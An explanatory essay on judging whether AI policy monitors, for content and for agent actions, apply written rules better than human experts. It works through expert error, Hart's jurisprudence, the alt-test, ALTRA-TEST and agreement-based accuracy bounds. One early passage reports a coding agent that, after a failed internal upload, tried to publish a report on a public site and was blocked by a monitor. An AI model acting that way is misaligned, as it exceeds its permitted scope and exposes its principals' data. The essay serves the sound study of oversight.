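# Demonstrating that an AI monitor applies a policy better than human experts

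## What would it mean to apply a policy better than the experts who define it?

An AI monitor is a model that reads an action or a piece of content and decides whether it complies with a policy. The policy is a set of written rules, often with a statement of their purpose. Some monitors check what people write on a platform, as human moderators do. Others check the work of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to do things like send email or delete files. Since the monitor does a human reviewer's job, developers usually compare it with human reviewers, preferably the ones who know the policy best.

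OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a content monitor that takes a policy and the text to check, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. Older moderation classifiers instead infer the rule from thousands of examples that people have labelled, without being given the policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that a policy contain an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria that separate violations from permitted content, and short examples close to the boundary, which is roughly what a company would give a new reviewer.

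Monitors for agents work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one that checks a coding agent's actions and blocks those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In one incident at Anthropic, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the monitor blocked the attempt. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a similar monitor for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. This monitor approves or denies an action based on the user's intent, the security policy and the action's likely impact.

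A monitor is scored against reference labels, the answers treated as correct for each case, which usually come from experts. OpenAI counts its monitor as accurate only if it matches the "golden set labels" for every policy in the prompt, and it trained an internal version by rewarding the model for matching human experts' correct judgments. *PASTA* (2026), a framework for checking descriptions of AI systems against laws and regulations, uses the median rating of three legal experts as the reference label.

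Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) point out in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* that treating human labels as the truth assumes that people are better than any model trained on their labels. The expert who supplied the reference labels scores 100% by construction, so a monitor can at best tie, and every disagreement counts against it, even when it was right. Trębacz and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem. Their monitor stopped 99.3% of test attacks of three kinds, and 90.2% once they added destructive deletions and data tampering. But the misses were mostly actions that the monitor had judged not serious enough to stop, and when the researchers reviewed them, they often agreed with the monitor.

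Xu and colleagues therefore separate a model's agreement with human labels from its accuracy against the "oracle label", and they complain that many benchmarks confuse the two. For a policy, the oracle label, or true label, is the decision the policy requires in a case, whether or not anyone knows it. Policy fidelity is how often a monitor's or an expert's decisions match the true label. A monitor could in principle have higher policy fidelity than the experts but score lower than they do when graded against expert labels. This makes sense only if a policy can require something beyond what its experts say it requires.

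### A rule about customer records

Suppose a company lets an AI agent handle email and files, under the rule that the agent must not send customer records outside the company without approval from the data-protection office. According to the policy, the rule exists because customers entrusted their data to this company alone, and a responsible person should look at any of it before it leaves. The company's compliance experts label each of the 1,000 actions in the agent's log as complying or violating, and a monitor does the same.

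Most actions in the log are easy to judge. The agent was allowed to look up an order number for a colleague in billing, and it broke the policy when it emailed a customer list to a stranger's private address with no approval on file. One action is harder to judge. The agent removed the names and addresses from a set of records and, without approval, sent the rest to a contractor who prepares the company's sales forecasts. It is unclear whether anonymised records are still "customer records", or whether a contractor who has worked with the company for years is "outside" it.

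Cases like this are common in real organisations. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a test built around an invented organisation whose 30 contacts include contractors, outside partners and departed staff. In one case, a user asks the agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file in the folder has a harmless name but is a headcount-planning document that only HR and management may see. The right verdict depends on who the recipient is and what the document is for, and neither fact appears in the conversation.

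### Three targets

If "correct" means whatever a particular expert says about a case, nobody can do better than that expert, and a monitor can at best match them. A manager who wants her own decisions reproduced while she is on leave might reasonably ask for this. But it is an odd account of applying a policy, because two experts who disagree about the contractor would both be accurate, and so would one expert who approved the transfer in the morning and condemned an identical one in the afternoon.

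A more demanding target is the verdict that the experts would settle on if they had enough time, all the facts and each other's arguments. Everyday verdicts fall well short of that. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had two people label 120 logged episodes in which an AI agent served customers of an airline or a shop. Both had the policy document in front of them, and they agreed on whether the agent had complied with it in 65% of episodes. They then met once, fixed a criterion and judged again separately, and agreement rose to 74%. They settled the rest at a further meeting, with a written justification for each label. Because the labels were yes or no, one person's first verdict must have differed from the final one wherever the two first disagreed, which was in about a third of the episodes. One of the two was Im and the other a product manager at the same organisation,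 so the figures describe careful readers rather than specialists in the policy. Wu and Gong also changed labels after closer inspection. They went through all 600 records of what the agents in their study had done and changed 32 of the labels that they had originally assigned to the cases, though some of those changes may reflect an agent that did something unexpected rather than a mistake about the rule.

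If the target is the verdict experts reach after deliberating together, a monitor can beat an expert working alone by matching that verdict more often, but it cannot beat the verdict itself. But in Im's account of the first meeting, the annotators did more than correct slips. They also decided that an episode complies if its final state complies, regardless of missteps the agent corrected along the way. That looks more like a choice the document had left open than a discovery about the policy, and annotators who made the opposite choice would have produced different "correct" labels.

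The remaining possibility is that "correct" means what the policy's text and purpose require. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors in this spirit. Each pairing of an agent's log with a policy has one correct verdict, which the monitor's verdict may or may not match. One of the policies forbids email to any recipient whose address does not appear in the user's messages. Whether a log violates that rule is a fact about the log. If a hundred experts overlooked the same forbidden address in the copy line, they would all be wrong, and a monitor that noticed it would be right. A monitor can be better than all the experts together only if "correct" is defined this way.

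The target also affects how to interpret scores. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading monitor. Such classifiers may have learned the policy better. But if the same people labeled the training and test data, the classifiers may instead have learned those people's habits, and the score would look the same in either case.

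### Final but not infallible

One worry is that nobody can look up what the policy requires independently of someone's verdict. The company has made its experts the final authority on the policy, so it is unclear what it would mean to say that they got it wrong.

Legal philosophers have asked this question about supreme courts, and the best-known answer is H. L. A. Hart's, in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart imagines a game whose players keep score themselves and mostly agree on how to apply the scoring rule. The game then acquires an official scorer whose rulings are final, so the players' own statements of the score no longer affect the result. The scoring rule stays the same, and the scorer has a duty to apply it as well as he can. If he is drunk or makes an honest mistake, he may record a run when the batsman never moved, and that run counts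 even though the ruling is wrong.

Hart contrasts this with "scorer's discretion", a game whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. That scorer could not make a mistake, because there would be nothing for him to get right. In cricket, the scorer's rulings are also final, but the scoring rule has a core of settled meaning that he is not free to depart from.

Hart also argues that a player who announces the score once a game has an official scorer is still applying the scoring rule, though unofficially, and not predicting what the scorer will say. Similarly, a monitor that flags an email the experts passed may be correctly applying a rule they misapplied, rather than badly predicting their ruling. The company can treat the experts' ruling as final, so that disputes end somewhere, without claiming that it was right. It changes little if the experts wrote the rule themselves.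 They can amend it, but until they do, they are reading the same text as everyone else and can misread it.

This answer has limits, because general words have what Hart calls an open texture, meaning that they clearly apply to some cases and unclearly to others. A rule against vehicles in the park plainly excludes a motor-car. It is unclear whether it excludes a child's electric toy car, because the people who made the rule never thought about toy cars and had not decided how much quiet to give up for the children's fun. Whoever rules on the toy car has to make a choice. The purpose of the rule can guide them to a sensible one, but the text does not determine the answer.

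The anonymised records may be a case of this sort, depending on the facts. If the contractor could easily match the records to named customers, the purpose of the rule counts heavily against the transfer, and an expert who approved it probably made a mistake. If nobody could ever match them, and the contractor works under the same duties as staff, the policy may have no answer until the company gives it one. If it has none, neither the monitor nor the experts can be more accurate, because there is no correct label to compare them with.

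The experts' practice sets another limit, because it can change the policy itself. Hart says that a game can survive some bad rulings, but if they become frequent and the players accept them, at some point the game has changed. Suppose the experts have allowed transfers to contractors for years, and management knows and accepts this. A monitor that flags every such transfer is enforcing a rule the company has abandoned. But if reviewers repeatedly fail to notice unapproved attachments, the rule about attachments hasn't changed, because nobody has accepted the result as right.

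### Clauses that leave the decision to someone

The opposing view is old. Hart quotes Bishop Hoadly, who held that the true lawgiver was whoever had absolute authority to interpret the law, rather than whoever first wrote it. Applied to monitors, this means that a policy is whatever its authors or their appointed experts decide, and that a monitor can at best be good at predicting their decisions. This describes some clauses exactly, but it fails as a theory of all policies. It can't account for a reviewer who rereads the policy and says "I got that one wrong", and it doesn't fit a clause such as a list of permitted email domains, which leaves the reviewer almost nothing to decide.

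*Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) discusses the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between three senses of "discretion", which helps to identify them. A decision can involve discretion because it takes judgment, because no one may overrule it, or because no standard from the relevant authority binds it. A sergeant ordered to take the five most experienced men on patrol must use some judgment, and he can choose wrongly. If he is ordered to take any five men, his choice may be foolish, but it cannot violate the order. Dworkin argued that Hart's view put judges in the position of the sergeant told to take any five men, and Shiner thinks this criticism fails.

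The phrase "without approval" in the customer-records rule is a free-hand clause. If the policy sets no conditions for approval, then any transfer that the data-protection office approved complies with this rule, even if approving it was unwise. A monitor can be right or wrong about whether the office approved a transfer, but it cannot know better than the office which transfers should count as approved. The same is true when a platform bans whatever its editors consider unsuitable. Hoadly was right about such clauses, and the most a monitor can do is predict what the office or the editors will decide.

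Words like "fair" and "reasonable" fall somewhere in between. Shiner, drawing on the legal theorist Frederick Schauer, observes that they give a good deal of power to whoever applies them. Hart's example is a law that requires an industry to charge a fair rate. An extortionate rate is plainly unfair, and one so low that nobody would run the business also defeats the law's purpose. Between these extremes, Hart sees reasonable compromises but no uniquely correct answer. If the company's policy told the agent to take "reasonable care" with customer records, posting them on a public website would violate it on any reading, but the choice between two decent methods of encryption might have no right answer. Hart's 1956 essay, which Shaw analyses in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, places discretion between arbitrary choice and the application of a determinate rule. Even without a right answer, one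 decision can be better reasoned than another, but accuracy is the wrong way to measure that difference.

People who build tests and monitors tend to exclude ambiguous material. Nagarajan and colleagues dropped two policies because their wording was ambiguous, and OpenAI advises policy writers to send ambiguous situations to manual review. This is sensible, but a good score may then reflect performance on only the settled part of a policy.

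### Random error, shared error and four claims

Experts make two kinds of error, which call for different remedies. Random error varies from expert to expert or from day to day. One reviewer misses an attachment at the end of a shift, and another misreads an address. These mistakes tend to cancel out when several people label the same case. Shared error is a mistake that most experts make in the same direction. Suppose all the reviewers learned from an old handbook that a sales manager's word counts as approval, although the current policy requires approval from the data-protection office. Asking more of these reviewers to label the case only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Missing facts have the same effect. In Wu and Gong's onboarding case, reviewers who saw only the conversation would let the agent share the whole folder, however many of them were asked.

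Monitors can also make both kinds of error. In Im's study, a model judging whether the agent had handled the request correctly gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged the same episode twice. Yet in about 40% of episodes it passed work that humans had labeled as failures, and in about 2% it made the opposite mistake. Because its errors were consistent, running it again would have corrected few of them.

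Consistency alone can be enough to outperform experts. Xu and colleagues cite Goldberg's 1970 finding that a simple statistical model trained to imitate experts' predictions could be more accurate than the experts. The model probably weighed the evidence as the experts usually did, but without their lapses. A monitor trained on expert labels might likewise apply a policy more accurately than the experts, though it would also keep any errors they share.

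For this reason, "better than the experts" can mean claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the monitor is better than a typical expert, meaning one picked at random. The method of Xu and colleagues can certify this claim, and a monitor could meet it just by never getting tired. Some published comparisons don't support even this claim, because the people in them are not experts. Anthropic inserted a dangerous command into the work of 1,053 paid professional testers, who caught it 13.6% of the time, while its monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic said it wanted to know whether the monitor was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, and the experiment does address that.

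Outperforming the best expert is harder, because that expert has fewer lapses. It also requires identifying the best expert, and the top scorer on a short test may just have been lucky.

A majority vote of experts is normally even harder to beat. Voting removes much of the random error, so a consistent monitor loses most of its advantage and has to be right on cases that most of the experts get wrong. But when experts share an error, the vote can be worse than the one colleague who noticed that the handbook was out of date. Anthropic's testers mostly erred in the same direction, and if the commands were about equally hard to spot, a majority vote among the testers would have approved nearly all of the commands.

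The strongest claim is that the monitor applies the policy better than a panel of experts who have checked the facts, reread the policy and had a chance to share what they know. This claim contradicts itself if the panel's settled verdict defines what is correct, but it is coherent if the policy's text and purpose do. Even then, it is hard to support. Suppose the monitor flags a transfer that the panel passed, and gives a reason. If the reason persuades the panel, the panel changes its verdict, and the monitor has only been shown to be better than the earlier verdict. If the panel is not persuaded, an outsider has to decide whether the panel is being stubborn or the monitor is wrong, and the outsider is probably worse at applying the policy than either.

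## What does agreement with a held-out panel of experts show?

A common way to compare a monitor with experts is to count how often each of them agrees with other experts. For a fair comparison, those other experts must be a held-out panel, which means that their labels weren't used to build the monitor and that the panel doesn't include the expert being compared with it. Suppose the company with the customer-records rule has four compliance experts. Three of them could vote on each action, and the company could count how often the monitor and the fourth expert each match the majority. If the monitor matches it more often, this may show that the monitor applies the policy better, depending on the kind of mistakes the experts make.

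### Random errors lower every score

Suppose that all labels are yes or no, that each expert is right in 85% of cases, and that the experts' mistakes are independent. Two experts agree when both are right (0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25% of cases) or both are wrong (0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%). They therefore agree in 74.5% of cases, even though each is right in 85%.

A majority of three experts is right more often than a single expert, who is right 85% of the time. The majority is right when all three experts are right or exactly two are, which happens in 0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 93.9% of cases. A perfect monitor would also score 93.9%, because it would disagree with the majority whenever the majority is wrong. The fourth expert agrees with the majority when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.85 × 0.939 + 0.15 × 0.061 = 80.7% of cases.

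Both scores are too low, but they are in the right order. In general, a monitor with accuracy *a* scores *aM* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *M*) against a panel whose majority is right with probability *M*. As long as *M* is above one half, a more accurate monitor gets a higher score. A bigger panel also raises the maximum score. With five such experts, a perfect monitor would score 97.3%.

The comparison favours the expert if the expert's own vote counts towards the majority. In a panel of three, an expert then disagrees with the majority only when both colleagues vote the other way. This happens in 12.75% of cases, so the expert agrees with the majority about 87% of the time. A monitor that is just as accurate but has no vote agrees with the same panel's majority 80.7% of the time. To match the expert's score, it would have to be right 92.4% of the time.

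### Shared errors can reverse the order

Now suppose the experts all learned from the old handbook, which accepted a sales manager's word as approval. This makes them all wrong on 10% of cases. On the rest, each is independently right 94.4% of the time, so each expert's overall accuracy is still about 85%. The table compares this situation with the previous one and adds a monitor that copies the consensus. This monitor always gives the answer the experts tend to give, so it repeats their shared mistakes but not their individual slips.

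| Experts' errors | Who is scored | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority of three other experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | Perfect monitor | 100% | 93.9% |
| All random | Typical expert | 85% | 80.7% |
| Shared on 10% of cases | Perfect monitor | 100% | 89.2% |
| Shared on 10% of cases | Typical expert | 85% | 94.2% |
| Shared on 10% of cases | Monitor that copies the consensus | 90% | 99.2% |

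With shared errors, the perfect monitor comes last. It loses a point on every case where the handbook is wrong, while the fourth expert gains one by making the same mistake as the panel. If each expert's accuracy stays at 85%, the order flips once the experts share errors on a little over 7% of cases, or about half of their mistakes, which isn't an extreme assumption.

The company would see only the last column, and it might find the other figures it can compute reassuring. Two experts who share these errors agree with each other in 90.5% of cases, compared with 74.5% when all errors are random. This high agreement is partly a result of the handbook, although people usually treat high agreement among experts as a sign of good labels.

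The consensus copier should rank above the typical expert, because it is right 90% of the time and the expert is right 85% of the time. Training on experts' labels can produce such a monitor. In Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), statistical models generally beat the clinical judges they imitated, even on new cases, probably because fitting a model to many judgments averages out the judges' lapses. This conflicts with *Rule Writing or Annotation*, which treated people's own accuracy as an effective upper bound for systems trained on their labels.

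Holding out the panel does not show whether a high-scoring monitor has learned the policy or the experts' habits. Agreement rates can still put limits on true accuracy if we add assumptions about the errors.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Another weakness of raw agreement scores is that nobody has set a pass mark for them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical procedure, the alt-test, for deciding when a language model may stand in for annotators, the people who label researchers' data. The test compares the model with each annotator in turn and gives a yes or no answer.

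At least three annotators and the model label the same randomly chosen cases. The test leaves out one annotator, say Anna. On each case, the model gets a point if at least as many of the remaining annotators chose its label as chose Anna's, and Anna gets a point if at least as many chose hers as chose the model's, so a tie gives both a point. The model's average over all cases is its advantage probability against Anna, which estimates how often its label is at least as good as hers. The test computes Anna's advantage probability against the model in the same way.

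A paired t-test on the case-by-case differences then checks whether the model's advantage probability is significantly higher than Anna's minus an allowance, ε. If it is, the model "wins" against Anna. Calderon and colleagues include the allowance because a model is cheaper and faster than a person, so a researcher might accept slightly worse labels from it. They suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.

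The procedure repeats this for every annotator and tightens the significance thresholds to account for the number of comparisons. The model passes if its winning rate, the share of annotators it wins against, is at least 0.5.

Suppose three of the company's experts and a monitor label 100 actions. The monitor is the only one to differ in 12 cases, and each expert is the only one to differ in 2. When the test leaves out Anna, the monitor has the worse label in 12 cases and the better one in 2, and the rest are ties. Its advantage probability is 88% and hers is 98%. The test allows a shortfall of twenty points against experts, and the monitor's ten-point shortfall is significantly smaller than that in a t-test (t = −2.8). The monitor therefore wins against Anna and, by the same calculation, against her two colleagues. It passes with a winning rate of 100%, even though it was the odd one out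 six times as often as any expert.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for tasks with separate categories, the model that does best on their test is the one that always predicts the annotators' majority vote. Its advantage probability against every annotator is 1. If Anna voted with the majority, she and the model gave the same label, so they tie. If she didn't, leaving her out removes a vote for her label and none for the majority's, so the model's label matches more of the remaining annotators than hers does. A monitor that applied the policy perfectly would therefore do worse than this model wherever the majority was mistaken.

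### Replacement and superiority

Statisticians call a test with such an allowance a non-inferiority test. Passing it means the AI is unlikely to be worse by more than the allowance. Passing a superiority test, which has no allowance, means the AI is probably better. The alt-test with an ε of 0.2 is a non-inferiority test with a large allowance.

Suppose three experts are each right 85% of the time, as in the first example, and their errors are independent. A monitor with accuracy *a* will then trail each expert by 0.7 × (0.85 − *a*) on average. The factor 0.7 is the probability that the two remaining experts are both right minus the probability that they are both wrong. A monitor that is right 60% of the time would trail by 17.5 points, which is within the allowance. With enough cases it would pass, even though 60% accuracy on yes/no questions is not much better than chance.

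The test's inventors got similar results in simulations. A simulated model as error-prone as the annotators passed the test with fewer than 50 cases when the allowance, ε, was 0.2, but it did not pass when ε was below 0.1. When they varied ε on real data, the four language models they examined failed at every value below 0.05, except on one set of restaurant ratings by crowd workers. So the passes they report for expert-labelled data depend on the allowance.

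None of this is a flaw in a test for replacement, since a company deciding whether to hire a fourth reviewer or run a cheap model may reasonably give up some accuracy to save money. But the savings are not evidence that the model applies the policy better. With three annotators, the model also has to beat only two of them, so it can pass while clearly losing to the best expert.

In an appendix, Calderon and colleagues adapt their test to check whether a model outperforms humans. They replace the remaining annotators' labels with gold labels, which the test treats as the truth, and set ε to 0. Their examples are exam questions with an answer key and neuroscience experiments with known results. They keep the winning rate because averages can mislead. If a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model beats the human average of 60 but beats only one of the three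 people.

Both changes are necessary. If a company set ε to 0 but kept the panel's labels, the consensus copier in the table would still beat every expert, and the perfect monitor would still lose to them. Gold labels help only if they do not contain the experts' shared errors. Calderon and colleagues note that gold labels often come from expert consensus. For a policy, that consensus could repeat the handbook's mistake.

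The paper also describes a version for researchers who have only one trusted expert. It checks whether the model matches that expert more closely than less qualified annotators do. A company could use this to learn whether a monitor or a group of junior reviewers better reproduces the judgment of the person who wrote the policy. This test cannot show that the monitor is better than that person, because that person's labels are the standard.

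Researchers describe the result of this test in different ways. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) applied it to two models that judge descriptions of parts of a neural network. Three graduate students labelled 50 cases per task, and ε was set to 0.15. On one task the model's average advantage probability was 0.897 and the students' was 0.885, a difference of less than one case in 50. The paper correctly concludes that the models can "reliably substitute" for human annotation. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) also used three graduate students, on 74 questions of one kind and 72 of another, and reports that the model "was able to outperform humans" in all cases. The model came closer than each student to the average score of the other two, but this shows only agreement and would also be true of a model that shared the students'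 mistakes.

### Which expert panels have models matched?

The alt-test paper classes the annotators of three of its ten datasets as experts. The models date from 2024 and include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do. The tasks are also fairly different from checking compliance with a policy.

In LGBTeen, experts answered ten questions about the emotional support in a reply to a queer teenager. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both passed, each with a winning rate of 0.75. In SummEval, people who had written papers on summarisation rated machine-written summaries. No model passed at first, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini passed once the prompt included four labelled examples. In MT-Bench, researchers and graduate students chose the better of two conversations, and no model passed with any prompting method. All of these results use the 20-point allowance.

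A model can also pass on a whole dataset but fail on parts of it. All six models failed on the same four of the ten LGBTeen questions, including those on the teenager's mental state and the completeness of the reply. A monitor might match experts on the clauses of a policy that come up most often and fail on one that matters more. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each aspect separately, which for a policy would mean testing each clause.

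But the more tests a researcher runs, the more likely it is that some will pass by luck. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automatic grading, ran the alt-test on 5,787 combinations of a model, a prompt and a grading criterion. Only 42% of the combinations passed, but there were 56 per criterion on average, and at least one passed for 90 of the 103 criteria. Someone who picks the best of 56 monitors needs to test it on new cases to confirm that it is as good as it looked.

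### Mixed panels

The alt-test works only if the same annotators label many of the same cases. Content reviewers usually work through a queue, so each case goes to whoever is free. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026), which shares authors with the alt-test paper, proposes a version for such data. It measures how a panel's agreement changes when the model replaces one member, rather than comparing the model with particular people.

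The test uses a bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to see how much a result varies. In each round, it draws cases at random, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each. It then copies this panel and replaces one of the three labels for each case with the model's. For both panels it computes Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. It subtracts the human panel's alpha from the mixed panel's and adds an allowance. The model passes if the result is above zero in about 95% of 300 rounds.

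The allowance is 10% of the human panel's disagreement. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.6, its disagreement is 0.4, and the mixed panel's alpha may drop by up to 0.04. This is much stricter than an ε of 0.2 in the older test, but a monitor less accurate than the experts can still pass. For example, if experts are right 85% of the time, with independent errors in both directions, and half the actions in the log violate the policy, a monitor that is right 80% of the time would pass with enough cases.

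Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, 11 of them small open ones, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Their main count covered 201 model-dataset pairs because not every model can handle every medium. With one standard prompting method, the models passed in 71 pairs (35%). With the best method for each pair, they passed in 95 (47%), though some of the increase may come from having several tries. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method.

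Results varied on the datasets closest to a content monitor's work. Some models passed the test when rating the severity of abuse in conversations with chatbots, but none passed when rating the severity of hate speech. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models matched the pool of 123 annotators. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within 13 demographic groups, only one of the four passed in every group, so whether a model agrees with a panel can depend on who is on it.

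In 49 of the 71 passing pairs, the mixed panel agreed more than the all-human one. Omar and colleagues take this to suggest that the model is a better choice than another annotator from the same pool. They may be right, since a model without random lapses would raise a panel's agreement. But a model that copied the consensus would also raise it, even on cases where the consensus is wrong.

The test can be checked against known answers on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with labels from many annotators and gold labels from the original image collection. The average annotator was right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of a model and a prompting method were at least that accurate, and eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that agreement indicates accuracy when the majority of annotators is nearly always right, as it probably is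 when people name the object in a photograph. It is weaker evidence about policies, because a whole team can come to share the same misreading of a policy.

Omar and colleagues say that their test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the human annotators. They did simulate a shared bias, by choosing one wrong label for each case and having annotators pick it in half of their mistakes. When only the humans had this bias, the share of better-than-human models that passed fell to 91%, while only 2% of the worse ones passed. This is limited reassurance, because the simulated annotators still made mistakes on different cases and shared only a tendency towards the same wrong answer. With the old handbook, everyone is wrong on the same cases, which is a harder problem and the reason the perfect monitor came last in the table.

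A failing result is just as ambiguous. On a dataset about the intensity of loneliness in texts, the human annotators had an alpha of 0.90, and none of the models passed. The models may have misjudged the texts, or the annotators may have followed a convention that the models had not been given. The models would fail in either case, and someone would have to review the disputed cases to find out which explanation is right.

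### Rare violations

Most actions a monitor reviews comply with the policy. If 2% are violations, a monitor that approves everything is right 98% of the time and will agree with almost any panel. It can pass the basic alt-test because it ties with the experts on nearly every case.

Something close to this happened in SummEval. When judging whether a summary was consistent with its source, the experts gave the top score 89% of the time and Mistral's small model gave it 97%. The model's scores correlated only 0.10 with the experts' scores, yet it won against all three experts. The other five models had correlations above 0.5 but won against none of the experts, largely because they gave the top score less often.

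Calderon and colleagues correct for this by weighting each case in inverse proportion to how common its majority label is. If the panel finds 2 violations among 100 actions, each violation gets a weight of 50 and each permitted action a weight of about 1, so the two groups count equally. A monitor that approves everything then does badly on half of the total weight and fails.

This weighting makes the result depend heavily on the two cases that carry half the weight. By the formula in the paper, the 100 weighted cases give only as much information as about 8 equally weighted ones. A company would do better to add more suspected violations to the test set before the experts label it. Weighting also doesn't correct for violations that the experts missed. The panel labelled these as permitted, so they keep the low weight, and a monitor that catches them still loses points.

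The newer test is less vulnerable, because Krippendorff's alpha corrects for the agreement that common labels produce by chance. In simulations, a model that always gave the most common label passed in at most 32% of runs, and only when the human annotators barely agreed. A model that labelled at random never passed when the humans' alpha was above 0.1, but usually passed when it was below 0.05. The paper therefore advises against using the test when the humans' alpha is under 0.2.

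### How many experts and cases?

Both tests of whether a model can replace human annotators need little data. The alt-test needs at least three annotators, since with two it can only show which of them the model resembles more. It also needs at least 30 cases for the t-test to be valid. In the experiments, 50 to 100 cases were usually enough at an ε of 0.2, and 100 to 150 at 0.1. The newer test needs at least three labels per case and about 100 cases. Yes/no tasks need more cases. With 200 simulated cases, 82% of the better-than-human models passed the newer test when there were two possible labels, and at least 98% passed when there were four or more.

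Showing that a monitor is better than an expert takes more cases than showing that it can replace one, because the test no longer allows the monitor to be slightly worse. Suppose a monitor is right 90% of the time and an expert 85%, all errors are random, and a majority of three other experts supplies the reference labels. A company would need about 700 cases to have a four-in-five chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that the monitor is better than this one expert, or about 540 if it knew the true labels. A study with 50 or 100 cases can support a claim of replacement but would probably miss an advantage of this size.

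Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could make a model look good by comparing it with weak annotators, and ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree with each other. But annotators who agree can still share errors. With five experts instead of three, the perfect monitor in the table would score 89.9% instead of 89.2%, and no panel from the same team, however large, could raise its score above 90%. Adding a few reviewers who learned the policy without the old handbook would help more, because they could disagree with the others on the cases the handbook got wrong.

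## Can accuracy be inferred when no one knows the true label?

A company can observe how often its experts agree with each other and with a monitor, but not how often any of them is right. But two very accurate experts must agree in most cases, so experts who often disagree can't all be very accurate. Xu and colleagues use this fact to build a test that can certify a monitor as more accurate than the average expert without any true labels.

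### A ceiling for the experts and a floor for the monitor

The test compares an upper bound on the experts' average accuracy with a lower bound on the monitor's accuracy. If the monitor's lower bound is higher than the experts' upper bound, the monitor must be more accurate than the experts are on average.

To get the ceiling, note that two experts agree whenever both are right, so their agreement rate is at least the probability that both are right. Xu and colleagues assume that when one expert is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. If *E₁* and *E₂* are two experts' labels and *T* is the true label, this means

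P(*E₁* = *T* | *E₂* = *T*) ≥ P(*E₁* = *T*).

The probability that both experts are right is then at least the product of their accuracies. Averaged over all pairs of experts, agreement is at least the square of average accuracy. Average accuracy is therefore at most *U*, the square root of average pairwise agreement.

This assumption is usually reasonable, because some cases are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone. It can fail for specialists. If two experts are each right in 80% of cases and never err on the same case, they agree in 60% of cases. The square root of 0.6 is 0.775, which is below their actual accuracy of 0.8.

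The floor, *L*, is the monitor's rate of agreement with the panel's combined label, such as a majority vote. When the panel is right, the monitor agrees with it only by being right too. When the panel is wrong, the monitor can agree only by making the same mistake. Xu and colleagues assume that on the cases the panel gets wrong, the monitor is at least as likely to give the true label as any particular wrong one. If *A* is the monitor's label, *V* is the panel's vote and *W* is any wrong label, this means

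P(*A* = *T* | *V* ≠ *T*) ≥ P(*A* = *W* | *V* ≠ *T*).

Under this assumption, when the panel is wrong, the monitor is right at least as often as it repeats the panel's mistake. Its accuracy is therefore at least *L*. With yes/no labels, this means the monitor is right in at least half of the cases the panel gets wrong. Xu and colleagues call the assumption mild because even random guessing satisfies it.

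The proof of the ceiling averages agreement over all pairs, including each expert paired with themselves. Experts always agree with themselves, so the ceiling is much too high for a small panel. Xu and colleagues therefore also use an approximate ceiling that leaves out self-agreement. They prove that it converges to the strict ceiling as the panel grows, but it can be too low for a small panel whose members differ a lot in accuracy. If two experts are always right and a third is right 55% of the time, their average accuracy is 85% but the approximate ceiling is 83.7%. If the experts are equally accurate, the approximate ceiling holds.

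Both *L* and *U* are estimates from a limited number of cases, *N*. Xu and colleagues allow for chance with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. They split the gap between floor and ceiling into two safety margins, *t_l* for the monitor's agreement with the panel and *t_u* for the experts' agreement with each other, so that

*L* − *t_l* = √(*U*² + *t_u*).

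The confidence score is then

*S* = 1 − exp(−2*N t_u*²) − exp(−2*N t_l*²).

The two subtracted terms limit the chance that either estimate is off by more than its margin. A simple rule sets *t_u* to half of *L* − *U*. Xu and colleagues also search numerically for the split that gives the highest score.

### Three experts and a perfect monitor

Suppose the same three experts, each right 85% of the time with independent errors, and a perfect monitor all label 1,000 actions. The experts' 74.5% agreement with each other gives an approximate ceiling of √0.745 = 0.863 on their accuracy, and the monitor's 93.9% agreement with the majority gives a floor of 0.939 on its accuracy. The simple rule gives margins of 0.038 and 0.054 and a confidence score of about 94%, while the best split gives a score of about 98%.

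The strict ceiling is less favourable. Three of the nine pairs are now experts paired with themselves, which raises average agreement to 0.83 and the ceiling to 0.911. The monitor still exceeds it, but by so little that 1,000 cases give a score of 8% at best. Reaching 95% would take about 5,500 cases.

More experts help because a larger panel's majority makes fewer mistakes, which raises a good monitor's floor. Self-agreement also makes up a smaller share of the pairs, which lowers the strict ceiling. With five such experts, the floor is 0.973, the strict ceiling is 0.892, and 1,000 cases give a score of 96%.

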